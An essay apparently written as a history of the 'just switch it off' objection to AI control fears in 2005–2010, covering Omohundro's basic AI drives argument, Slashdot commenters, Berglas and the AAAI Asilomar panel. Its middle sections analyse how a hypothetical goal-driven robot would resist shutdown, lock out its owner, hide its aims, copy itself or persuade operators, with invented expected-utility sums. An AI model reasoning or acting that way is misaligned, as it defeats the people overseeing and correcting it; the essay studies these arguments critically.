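# The "just switch it off" objection to fears of losing control of AI, 2005–2010

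## What switching a machine off requires

The switch-off objection is the claim that a misbehaving machine is no lasting danger because people can cut its power or stop its program. In the late 2000s it was a common answer to the worry that people might lose control of artificial intelligence (AI). Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, California, later wrote that roboticists often told nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" In *The Kill Switch* (2016), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, the blogger recalled a colleague who used to say that computers would never be dangerous because anyone could pull the plug on one that "got cheeky".

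On 3 March 2008, Omohundro told a workshop of AI researchers at the University of Memphis that he thought this answer was wrong. Ron Arkin, who had spoken about the ethics of military robots, had closed by suggesting that some of the audience might have preferred a talk on chess machines. Omohundro responded that even a chess robot could do harm. In his ten-minute talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that if the robot started behaving badly, "you might think you can just unplug it", but it would try to stop you. It would also break into other computers to copy itself and steal resources. His reason, in brief, was that the robot could not win any more games without power.

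Whether he was right depends on what has to happen between the first sign of a fault and the machine being switched off. It also depends on what sort of machine he had in mind, which was less clear than it sounds.

### The people in the debate

The idea behind these worries goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that could beat people at every such task would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this hypothetical process, in which each improvement speeds the next, an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, later popularised the term "the Singularity" for the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the hopeful case in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005),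 promising great wealth and very long lives.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how AI could go badly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes the danger that people need scarce resources to live and a powerful AI might have other uses for those resources. The institute's researchers dismissed stories of resentful robots. Yudkowsky (2006) had earlier warned that people conclude too early that they understand AI, at the start of a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Oxford published in 2008.

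The institute also presented the argument to paying audiences at its Singularity Summits, the first of which was at Stanford in 2006. The second was in San Francisco in September 2007, and Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reported from the hall that the institute had given the keynote to a sceptic, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. Omohundro also spoke there. By October 2009 the event had moved to New York, where Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, put attendance at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498.

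Omohundro's audience in Memphis was smaller and more technical. His workshop followed AGI-08, the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, whose organisers wanted the field to return to its original aim of building intelligence as a whole. They expected 100 researchers, mostly scientists with doctorates, according to the press release in Cyber-Sapiens' *Taking AI to next level* (2008).

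Most established AI researchers found the talk of intelligence explosions and lost control overblown. In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel whose chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that it was sceptical of both. Some five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the Singularity in June 2008, and its opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, repeated the joke that the Singularity was "the rapture of the geeks". Brooks expected powerful AI to arrive, but in his article for the same issue, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), he denied that it would come from a sudden "big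 bang".

Omohundro had expected audiences to agree that resistance to shutdown was a problem and start designing around it. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), people stood up at his lectures, red in the face and screaming.

Some of this was a disagreement about dates. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* collects widely differing forecasts. Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2030. Attendees at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, asked to assume massive new funding, gave a median date of 2045 for a 50% chance of a machine far beyond human level. MIRI concedes that people who travel to such a conference are likely to think general intelligence achievable. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, 41% of participants thought machines would never reach the human level. Someone who expects no such machine this century has little reason to ask whether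 anyone could turn it off, so the two camps often had different machines in mind when they argued about switching it off.

### What machines could do in 2008

The machines that existed at the time were a long way from Omohundro's chess robot. AI researchers had set out to build general intelligence, found it very difficult, and turned to specific tasks in what Williams's *CFP* (2007), the AGI-08 organisers' call for papers, describes as "relatively narrow domains". A narrow system is a program competent at one kind of task, such as chess or share trading, and at nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and other narrow systems outdid people at searching large databanks or detecting underwater mines.

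Outside those domains there was very little. The robot that ordinary people were most likely to own was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner. *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums* (Baker, 2008) described how it used several sensors to adjust to different floors and avoid obstacles. Machine vision was still far behind human sight. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a set of extracts from the IEEE Spectrum report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a test in which a machine looks at a picture and concisely describes what is happening in it. They wrote that no program came close to passing.

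A year later, people were still worried about machines of this sort. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with three of them: a robot that could open doors and find electrical outlets to recharge itself, computer viruses that no one could stop, and Predator drones, which people still flew by remote control. The newspaper captioned a photograph of the robot "Servant now, master later?"

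Finding an outlet when the battery runs low is a task that engineers can build into a robot like any other. The robot can therefore look after its own power supply without understanding what a person reaching for the cord is about to do, or being able to prevent it. The viruses were hard to get rid of even though they had little or no intelligence, and so were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without a user's help.

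Nobody who feared losing control of AI claimed to know how to build the kind of machine they feared. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they did not know how to make an AI with human-level intelligence, and so could not be confident that one would arrive in the next few decades. They argued about what such a machine would do if someone built one.

### A narrow goal is not a narrow competence

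The word "narrow" caused confusion in this debate because it can describe either a machine's purpose or its abilities. A single-objective system pursues one goal, but its competence may be narrow or broad. Deep Blue was a single-objective system with narrow competence. Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal, but it needs broader competence to resist being unplugged. It has to represent itself as an object that runs on electricity, predict that a person is about to cut the supply, work out that this would mean fewer games won, and find some way to interfere. To copy itself, it also has to break into computers. A program could play chess better than any human without any of these abilities.

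Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that inspecting Deep Blue could not establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might reveal that the program searches the game tree for winning positions. The game tree is the branching set of moves and replies from a given position. They were making a different point, but the example is useful here because the game tree does not include the machine's plug or its operators.

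A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine far better than people at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion. The term in this sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who explicitly included social skills, which a machine could use to talk someone out of switching it off. MIRI borrowed a definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg, who measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Neither definition specifies which goals, so a superintelligence could in principle have no goals beyond chess.

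Omohundro's listeners could easily miss the distinction, and he did little to clarify it. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and he limited his argument to "sufficiently powerful" systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the published paper, uses the phrase "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". But in Memphis he also said that his claim covered "all the systems we have discussed at this conference", and none of those systems could fight off its owner. Read charitably, he meant that they would behave this way once somebody had made them powerful enough, but a listener could also have concluded that an ordinary shop-bought chess program would.

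Some readers did take Omohundro to be describing existing programs. In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blogger understood the argument to be about AIs "of the kind we already have", and objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. The objection is right about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to the robot in Omohundro's argument, which he supposed could act in the world and reason about the effects of its actions.

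People also made the opposite mistake. Those who laughed at the chess robot often inferred that any machine built to play chess must be harmless because chess is harmless. Omohundro's paper set out to attack this inference, which fails for any machine with enough competence outside the game. How much competence is enough depends on what the machine would have to do to defeat a shutdown.

### Five questions about a shutdown

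Switching off a robot vacuum cleaner is almost a single act, but even that depends on several conditions. Suppose an owner hears a Roomba pulling in the fringe of a rug, walks over and turns it off. This works because the Roomba does nothing to prevent it, and because the owner notices before the rug is ruined and decides to act. There is also only one machine to stop, and the house can do without it for an afternoon.

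Any shutdown depends on the same five conditions, which the table lists as questions about a machine. The operator in the table is the person or organisation able to switch the system off. Writers of the period made four replies to the switch-off objection, each of which amounts to answering "no" to at least one of these questions.

| Question | Reply that rests on a "no" | What the reply claims |
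|---|---|---|
| Does the machine leave the switch alone? | Anticipation reply | The machine foresees the shutdown and resists it |
| Do people notice the fault in time? | Anticipation reply | The machine foresees the shutdown and hides its aims |
| Does the operator decide to act? | Persuasion reply | The machine convinces the operator not to use the switch |
| Does the switch reach every running copy? | Copies reply | The program runs on many computers, so stopping one does not stop it |
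| Can people bear the loss? | Dependence reply | People rely on the system so heavily that they will not accept the harm of losing it |

The anticipation reply appears twice because a machine that foresees its own shutdown could respond in two different ways. Omohundro's robot fights, while Yudkowsky and colleagues described an unsafe AI that imitates a benevolent one until it is powerful, because being destroyed would stop it from pursuing its goals. The persuasion reply usually came up over a related proposal, to keep a superintelligence in a "box" without internet access. MIRI answered that such a machine would find more persuasive ways to get people to let it out than anyone can imagine. Omohundro made the copies reply together with the anticipation reply. To illustrate the dependence reply, the *Kill Switch* blogger gave the example of a computer running air traffic control, and asked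 whether anyone could get all the planes down safely with pencil and paper.

An operator might refuse to switch the machine off because it has persuaded him not to, or because he has worked out for himself what would be lost in a shutdown. The machine stays on in both cases, but its role is entirely different. A refusal based on that loss therefore belongs under the question about loss, and the question about the operator's decision covers anything else that might stop him.

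The objection holds only if the answer to all five questions is "yes", so a single "no" is enough to rebut it. This is less of an advantage for the worried side than it seems, because the "no" has to be true of the machine under discussion. A worm that nobody can eradicate is good evidence that a switch can fail to reach every copy of a worm. It is not evidence that a machine will persuade its operator not to switch it off, or that a chess program that cannot spread would be hard to shut down. The objection also concerns only lasting danger. If the operator notices a fault a day late, the shutdown has still worked, unless something irreversible happened during the delay.

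The replies differ most in how capable the machine must be. A machine needs some model of the people who control it to resist a shutdown, hide from one or argue an operator out of it. A program can run on ten thousand computers without one, and people can come to depend on a system with no intelligence at all if it does something they need and they have given up the means of doing it by hand.

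## The case that a switch is enough

Most people who thought they could always unplug a troublesome machine gave the idea no more than a sentence, because they saw nothing to explain. Much of the evidence that people raised the objection therefore comes from writers who wanted to refute it. The remark about roboticists and nervous onlookers comes from Omohundro's *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), and his publisher repeated it in a press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*. The passage does not name any of the roboticists. On the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro attributed the same answer to people in general. Berglas's *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008) has a section called "But We Could Just Turn It Off", which immediately replies that this is "easier said than done". Berglas was still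 revising the essay in January 2012.

Slashdot, a technology news site popular with programmers, is a better source for supporters' views in their own words. On 26 July 2009 a user posted a summary of The New York Times story about worried scientists, and readers left 652 comments. Those who weren't worried gave three reasons. Some pointed out that a computer needs electricity and that people control the supply. Others doubted that a machine would care whether it was on or off. Others thought no machine of the day could resist being switched off. Someone could be wrong about a machine's motives and still be right that people could cut its power, so anyone refuting the objection has to answer all three.

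People did argue this way in the 2009 thread, and other readers, acting as volunteer moderators, liked some of the arguments enough to raise their scores, which went up to five. The thread can't show how common the arguments were, because everyone in it chose to be there and much of the discussion on Slashdot was about whether robots would take low-paid jobs and what would then happen to the people who had done them. The scores are also a poor guide to majority opinion, since moderators gave full marks both to a commenter who argued that an AI need not fear being off and to one who asked whether people call it war when they exterminate the rodents in their house.

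### The plug

In a comment titled "Scientists watch too many movies", one Slashdot user argued that people could take back control from a hostile machine "immediately and decisively". The user wrote that computers run on electricity that people supply, that people can also shut off any important system or isolate it from the network, and that a hostile machine has no way to change this.

This is the most ambitious version of the switch-off objection, because it is meant to work however clever the machine is. Even a very clever machine needs electricity and working hardware, and in 2009 people had to fuel the power stations and replace the failed disks. The commenter had also considered the obvious workaround, in which the machine manoeuvres people into building robots to do this work. The commenter thought that the resulting system would be inefficient and would not last long, and that the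 machine would have little reason to want it while people were already doing the job.

The rest of the comment weakens the case. The commenter expected a hostile AI to hide its intentions and to deal with troublesome people by secretly giving other people reasons to fight them. The commenter meant this to be reassuring, because a machine that depends on willing human labour would probably have people do things that were good for them. But people can take back control immediately only if they know they have lost it, so a machine that can start a war without anyone noticing its part in it has little need to protect its power supply.

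Berglas challenged the objection differently, by asking who "we" are. He wrote that nobody can simply turn off a computer that belongs to another company or government, and that some of the scientists who developed the atomic bomb had tried to stop it and failed. This is a fair point about people who don't own the computer, but it doesn't show that the owner couldn't turn it off, and the objection is most plausible when it is about the owner.

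Berglas agreed with the people he was answering that a program needs hardware and that people can withhold it. But he expected that by the time anyone tried to switch an AI off it would be too late, so he wanted to restrict the hardware years in advance. He proposed banning the production of faster computer chips, and ideally destroying many of the existing ones, to deprive any AI of processing power. He reasoned that a small team anywhere might write the program, but making advanced chips takes huge investment and many kinds of specialist, so governments could control chips much as they control nuclear fuel. He thought that a 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990, would run nearly all the applications people really need.

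### Why a machine might not mind

Another Slashdot commenter, with a score of five, complained that machines in films always have human motives. Emotions might belong only to biological brains, the commenter suggested, and gave antidepressants as evidence that moods depend on the brain's chemistry as well as on its network of neurons. Even the supposedly logical machines in films want to survive, and the commenter asked why they should. A machine might just as well reason like this:

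1. Anyone can copy my code to other hardware at no cost, so I am not unique.
2. People created me to do what they want.
3. When people shut me down, I simply stop existing until they start me again.
4. So it makes no difference to me whether I am on or off.

The commenter added that people might switch such machines off every night, in which case being off would be routine.

This is a better argument than the joke about unplugging, and part of it is clearly right. A program doesn't come to fear death merely by becoming good at reasoning. Anyone who claims that it will try to stay on has to explain where the motive comes from.

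But the argument depends mostly on step 2. A machine that pursues only what its operators want has no reason to resist when they want it off. Without that step, the others prove much less. The existence of copies is reassuring only if somebody runs one of them. Step 3 describes being off fairly, but if the machine has a job of its own to finish, that job doesn't get done while the machine is off. The step also treats what people made the machine for as if it were what the machine actually pursues. Programmers can intend to write an obedient program and end up with one that pursues something slightly different, and then the reasoning on the list is no longer the machine's reasoning.

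People who feared AI could accept everything the commenter said about emotions. One was Starglider, the technical director of a small AI start-up and a former research associate at the Singularity Institute. In *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*, a forum thread from about 2009, another member asked him whether an AI built to serve people would come to resent serving its inferiors. He replied that resentment is a very human emotion, which he doubted even dogs had, and that an AI was unlikely to have it unless somebody put it there. Yet he also thought that a general AI built without special precautions would probably wipe out humanity. He and the Slashdot commenter could agree that machines lack human feelings and still disagree completely about the danger, so the lack of feelings does not settle whether a machine would interfere with its off switch.

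A different commenter on Slashdot reached the same conclusion from the opposite premise. This person wrote that anything with human intelligence would quickly rebel if it learned that it had to spend its existence processing data. Nobody would want to buy such a machine, such as a translation program that got sick of medical texts. The commenter therefore expected people to develop machines to about the level of an obedient dog and stop there. This prediction assumes that customers could tell an obedient machine from a disobedient one before they bought it.

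### Nothing that could resist

The simplest reason not to worry was that no existing machine came close to resisting anybody. One commenter, annoyed with the New York Times reporter John Markoff over his story, wrote that there had been no advance in machine intelligence that should worry anyone whose job involved some thinking. Slashdot's readers, the commenter argued, would have been the first to hear of one. Another said that the danger had always been "5 to 20 years away", and that AI programmers mostly saw their programs go off on ridiculous tangents. Someone else repeated the old joke about a computer that won at chess but was "no match for me at kickboxing".

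This argument is very strong for the machines of 2009. It needs no theory of what a machine would want, and anyone could check it by looking at what programs did. People who worried about losing control of AI did not dispute it. Starglider wrote that every project to build general AI had failed, "mostly utterly", and guessed that fewer than a thousand people in the world were paid to do such work. Berglas thought that computers were nearly powerful enough to run an intelligent program but admitted that nobody knew how to write one.

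They differed from the Slashdot sceptics on how long this would last. Starglider believed that existing hardware was already adequate and that somebody might solve the problem at any time through sheer insight. Berglas called it extremely reckless to assume that people could never build an intelligent machine just because they could not do so yet. In the thread, one reply to the attack on Markoff conceded that programmers had "pretty much tried and failed", but suggested that better medical imaging might one day let engineers copy a human brain instead of designing a mind from scratch. None of them had much evidence that such a machine was close, but they did show that the argument from competence, unlike the argument about electricity, has to be made again whenever the machines improve.

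The argument that a switch is enough also leaves out the harm that simple software can do. One highly rated commenter wasn't worried about a "massive uber AI" but did worry about simple programs that trade shares or run power grids, because nobody could foresee how large numbers of them would interact.

### The AAAI panel

The researchers on the AAAI's panel held a more careful version of the sceptical view. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the AAAI's president, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's web page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist; and Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car Stanley had driven itself across the desert in 2005. Neither Omohundro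 nor anyone from the Singularity Institute was on the list.

The members discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the transfer of genetic material between organisms. But Horvitz and Selman cautioned against comparing the two meetings further. The biologists had halted some of their experiments and needed rules urgently, whereas AI researchers openly described their progress as "somewhat disappointing".

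The panel had three subgroups. One, on "pace, concerns, control", examined the public's fears, including the fear of losing control. Another looked at problems likely to arise sooner, such as threats to privacy and the possibility that criminals would write viruses and worms able to learn and reason. The third dealt with ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when a partly autonomous system makes a serious mistake and how people will react to a machine that displays feelings it does not have.

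In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman recorded the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The panel also wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to explain why researchers felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman gave very few of those reasons in the report. They mentioned slow progress and the habit among futurists and science-fiction writers of dwelling on extreme outcomes, but they did not argue that a powerful machine would be easy to stop or mention plugs or switches.

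That makes it hard to cite the panel in support of the switch-off objection. Its members knew better than almost anyone what the programs of 2009 could do, so their confidence deserves a lot of weight on that question, but less on what a far more capable machine would do. None of them had seen such a machine, and readers have no reasoning to check. The report also leaves unclear whether they thought it would be controllable or just thought nobody would build it.

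The panel did, however, agree that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a study of the different forms it might take. Ordinary software faults are reason enough to want verification, so this does not show that the panel believed in runaway machines. Still, anyone who needs to work out in advance what a system might do is not relying on the switch alone. The subgroup on shorter-term problems came closest to the operator's position when it asked for machines that could explain their goals and uncertainties, and for smoother transitions between automated reasoning and human control.

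In slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". By then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. He did not mention any new argument about motives or shutdowns. This suggests that much of the earlier calm was due to the limited abilities of machines at the time.

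### The newspaper's version

Markoff's story came out on 25 July 2009, before the interim report, and most people who heard of the panel heard of it from him. He described scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Further on, The New York Times reported that the same scientists thought a computer like Hal, the murderous machine in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off, and that they generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences.

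Their more immediate worries were about what a criminal might do with a program that could pass for a human voice, and which jobs would disappear. They also thought that robots able to kill without a human decision either existed already or soon would. Mitchell told Markoff that the meeting had made him want to speak out, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others were collecting on people's private lives. Horvitz compared the excitement about superintelligence to belief in the Rapture. The one precaution in the story that resembles pulling a network cable is that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory.

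Markoff's article doesn't contradict the interim report, but its emphasis is almost the reverse. Horvitz and Selman described experts who were broadly comfortable and saw some useful work to do, while Markoff began with the alarm and left the scepticism for later. The user who posted the summary on Slashdot exaggerated the difference by quoting the alarmed opening and the remark about the Rapture and leaving out the passage on superintelligences. Commenters told the scientists to stop watching films, and one proposed revoking their degrees. The commenter who accused Markoff of knowing nothing about computers largely agreed with the panel about the field's progress.

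## Why a machine with one goal might resist being switched off

A year before the Slashdot commenter asked why a logical machine should want to survive, Omohundro (2008) had published an answer in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that nobody has to program a wish to survive into a chess robot. If the robot has the goal of playing chess and is good enough at working out how to achieve it, it already has a reason to stay on. The anticipation reply therefore doesn't require machines to have feelings or to fear death.

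### The argument step by step

Omohundro's robot chooses its actions by expected utility. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better. To get the expected utility of an action, the robot multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It does this for every action open to it and takes the one with the highest total. The rest follows quickly:

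1. The robot's utility function counts games of chess.
2. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a future in which someone has unplugged it scores very low.
3. Any action that makes unplugging less likely therefore raises the number of games the robot can expect.
4. Unless that action uses up more games than it saves, it has the higher total, and the robot takes it.

Staying on is now an instrumental subgoal, which the robot pursues only because it helps with the chess. No programmer wrote any code for self-protection. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and wrote in the abstract of his paper that he expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Years later, he reduced the argument to one sentence and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has an even shorter version, "You can't fetch coffee if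 you're dead", about a robot on an errand.

Omohundro (2013) extended this reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so the robot would not count the roboticist's death as a harm to be weighed against playing chess.

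Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to argue that a machine would come to act as if it were maximising some expected utility. An agent that does not act this way can lose resources and get nothing in return. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they have discovered, but a machine that could examine and rewrite its own program would have a reason to remove all of them in advance. He therefore expected neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms to behave in much the same way once they were powerful enough to improve themselves.

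The theorem proves less than this suggests. It is about consistency, and a program that consistently ranks chess moves and has no other preferences satisfies it. Such a program has no circular preferences to exploit, but it also has no reason to protect its power supply. Critics in online forums also complained that if you can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, you can describe anything as maximising something, even a stone rolling down a hill, so the description predicts nothing. Omohundro avoids this problem by fixing the goal first and working out the behaviour from it. But the prediction that the robot will guard its plug then depends on the goal and the robot's abilities, and very little on the theorem.

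### The sums, with invented numbers

Omohundro gave no figures for this argument, so those below are made up. Suppose a robot wants to play as many games as possible and expects to play 100,000 more. It estimates a 10% chance that its owner is about to switch it off for good. It could prevent this by locking the door to the room with the socket, but that would take as long as playing 1,000 games.

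If the machine accepts the risk, it has a 90% chance of 100,000 games and a 10% chance of none, for an expected total of 90,000. If it locks the door, it is certain to get 100,000 minus 1,000, or 99,000, so it locks the door.

On average, the switch would lose the robot 10,000 games, and guarding against it takes only 1,000, so the robot would lock the door for any risk above 1%. The lock doesn't have to be reliable either. If it keeps the owner out only one time in eleven, the robot has a ten in eleven chance of staying on to play the remaining 99,000 games. That gives an average of 90,000, exactly what it would get by doing nothing. Any lock that works more often than one time in eleven is worth trying, assuming a failed attempt has no other consequences. But an owner who finds the robot tampering with the lock will probably switch it off sooner, which gives such a machine a reason to hide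 its aims until it can expect to succeed.

A shorter future would change the answer. If the robot had only 5,000 games left, a 10% risk would mean an expected loss of 500, so it would not be worth giving up 1,000 to prevent it. Other changes to the robot would reverse the result even if it had many games left. The figures in the table are the robot's own estimates.

| The robot | Games expected if it does nothing | Games expected if it locks the door | What it does |
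|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 90,000 | 99,000 | Locks the door |
| Does not know that it has a switch | 100,000 | 99,000 | Plays chess |
| Can do nothing except move chess pieces | 90,000 | Not an option | Plays chess |
| Cares only about the current game | 0.9 | 0 | Plays chess |
| Counts games by any robot, and has an equally good replacement waiting | 100,000 | 99,000 | Plays chess |

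A robot that does not know about the switch is wrong about its prospects. Its owner is just as likely to switch it off as before, so it will actually play 90,000 games on average, but it acts on what it believes, and it believes that locking doors is a waste of time. The robot that can only move chess pieces may know everything about the switch, and could even predict the minute of its own shutdown, but it has no way to prevent the shutdown.

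The robot whose goal covers only the current game stays at the board because leaving to lock the door would make it lose on time. But if it could lock the door between moves by sending a signal, without hurting its game, it would do so, because that would raise its chance of finishing the game from 90% to 100%. A short-term goal limits how hard and how long a machine will try to stay on, but it doesn't remove the reason to resist.

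The last row tests the premise that an advanced machine will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a page from a forum where many people worried about AI, uses this premise to explain self-preservation. If a replacement would do the job equally well, and the machine cares about the job and not about who does it, being switched off doesn't set back its goal. The Slashdot commenter's point about copies is right to that extent. But the machine has to trust the replacement. Omohundro thought that even a machine with many copies would usually protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

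### What the robot needs

Taken together, the cases give a list of what a machine must have before it resists for Omohundro's reason:

- a model of the world that includes the machine itself, its power supply and the people who can cut it
- the ability to plan with actions that reach beyond the board
- a goal about the future, with enough at stake to justify the trouble
- no equally good way for the goal to succeed without it
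- nothing else in its goal that counts heavily enough against resisting

Omohundro knew that his argument depended on something like the first two. He defined an intelligent system as one that acts "in the world", and in discussing how a machine would come to protect its goals, he assumed that it had "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He thought that machines would develop good models of themselves because a machine that rewrites its own program carelessly might damage its goal. This may well be true of a machine that is already rewriting its program with a purpose, but it does not explain how an ordinary program would start doing so.

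Programmers may have good reasons to give a machine a goal about the world. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can simply change the number instead of playing chess. He compared this to rats that press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and refuse food. His solution was to define the goal in terms of what people actually want to happen in the world. That is a sensible way to stop the robot from cheating, but it also gives the robot a goal that a person can frustrate by switching it off.

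### Whether chess was a good example

Omohundro limits his argument to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but his example of a chess robot makes that limit very easy to overlook. He opens his paper by asking whether building such a robot could do any harm, and answers that it will "indeed be dangerous unless it is designed very carefully". He does not say there that the robot has to be far more capable than any existing chess program.

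The word "powerful" is also misleading, because a faster computer only lets a chess program look further ahead in the same game. Omohundro's argument depends on a program that can reason about more than chess, so "sufficiently general" would have been a better phrase.

Omohundro later explained that he chose chess because the goal is simple to understand and seems harmless, so nobody can blame the robot's harmful behavior on a harmful goal. The example is excellent for showing that harmless goals can have harmful consequences, but poor for showing which machines are at risk of behaving this way.

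Russell's coffee robot is a better example. To fetch coffee from another room, a machine needs a model of rooms, obstacles and people who get in the way, so the errand requires most of the abilities on the list. Tim Tyler, who made videos and wrote essays on machine intelligence, used a gold-mining machine for a similar purpose. It also has to deal with the physical world to do its job. In Tyler's undated essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, the machine digs up the entire planet in search of gold and resists all attempts to switch it off, because being switched off would slow production.

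Some of Omohundro's critics thought the limit made the argument empty, because he had imagined a machine with exactly the properties that lead to resistance and then announced that it would resist. The criticism has some merit, since the argument doesn't establish whether such a machine will ever exist. But the people in his Memphis audience were trying to build general intelligence, so a warning about what happens if they succeed is of some use to them, even if it doesn't apply to the programs they had already written.

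### A goal with no meaning off the board

The blogger for the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems objected that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the moves it searches. The blogger thought that, strictly, only the programmers have goals, but was willing to talk as if the program had one too, since designers find this a useful way to think about algorithms. But "winning" ranks only positions on a board, so a plan to guard the power supply is not among the program's options, and would be neither good nor bad by its goal even if the program could carry it out. The blogger added that this holds whether the program uses rules, neural networks or evolutionary methods, which directly challenges Omohundro's claim that the design does not matter.

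The blogger then considered the reply that someone might build a program with a wider space to search, and answered that this begs the question. If we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, the blogger wrote, we should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This concedes more than the blogger seems to have noticed. Omohundro and the blogger now agree that the chess program will do nothing and that a machine with a wide range of actions may do something terrible. They disagree only about whether anyone should be surprised. Nobody should be surprised by the drone, because its designers gave it weapons. But a robot doesn't need weapons to lock a door. Engineers who want a household robot to fetch a chessboard from a cupboard will let it include doors, rooms and people in its plans, and they may not realize that this also gives it a way to stop its owner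 from unplugging it.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on LessWrong, raises another problem for Omohundro's argument. It imagines a robot that fires at anything its camera registers as blue, so it appears to have the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world. In a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. Even if the robot had human-level intelligence and knew exactly what a projector is, it would do the same thing if the code that controls its firing were unchanged.

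To resist being switched off, a machine must use a model of the world that includes itself to choose its actions. A chess program with an encyclopaedia in its memory, including an article on electrical plugs, would be no more dangerous than one without it if the program didn't use the encyclopaedia to choose its moves. Omohundro's robot does use what it knows, because he defined it as a machine that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Real machines might not all fit that definition, even if they are intelligent.

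### Agents that do not behave this way

Omohundro claimed that the same logic covers anything trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. The claim can therefore be checked against existing cases, and many of his critics thought it failed. People are the most capable planners known, yet someone who wants dinner and finds the cupboard empty does not usually rob the neighbours, even when robbery would work.

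The usual explanation for why people don't rob others to get dinner is that they also care about their neighbours, or at least about staying out of prison, and these concerns outweigh what they would gain. This fits Omohundro's account of drives, which he expected systems to act on only where nothing contradicts them. His chess robot has nothing to contradict them. Omohundro compared it to a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess, and gave estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of the population but 20% of prisoners. He pointed out that laws and their enforcement usually keep such people from doing harm, and he wanted something similar for machines.

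The answer keeps the argument valid but weakens its predictions. If a person's other goals can cancel the drive, so can a machine's, and the fact that a machine has goals no longer shows that it will resist being switched off. Some critics went further and denied that people maximise anything. They argued that there is no formula a person would call the only thing that matters. Tyler's side replied that you can always write a person's scruples into the formula as penalties. That may be true, but when a formula has thousands of penalties, you can no longer quickly infer that a machine that wants to play chess will resist being unplugged. The argument is strongest for a broadly competent system that, unlike a person, has only one objective.

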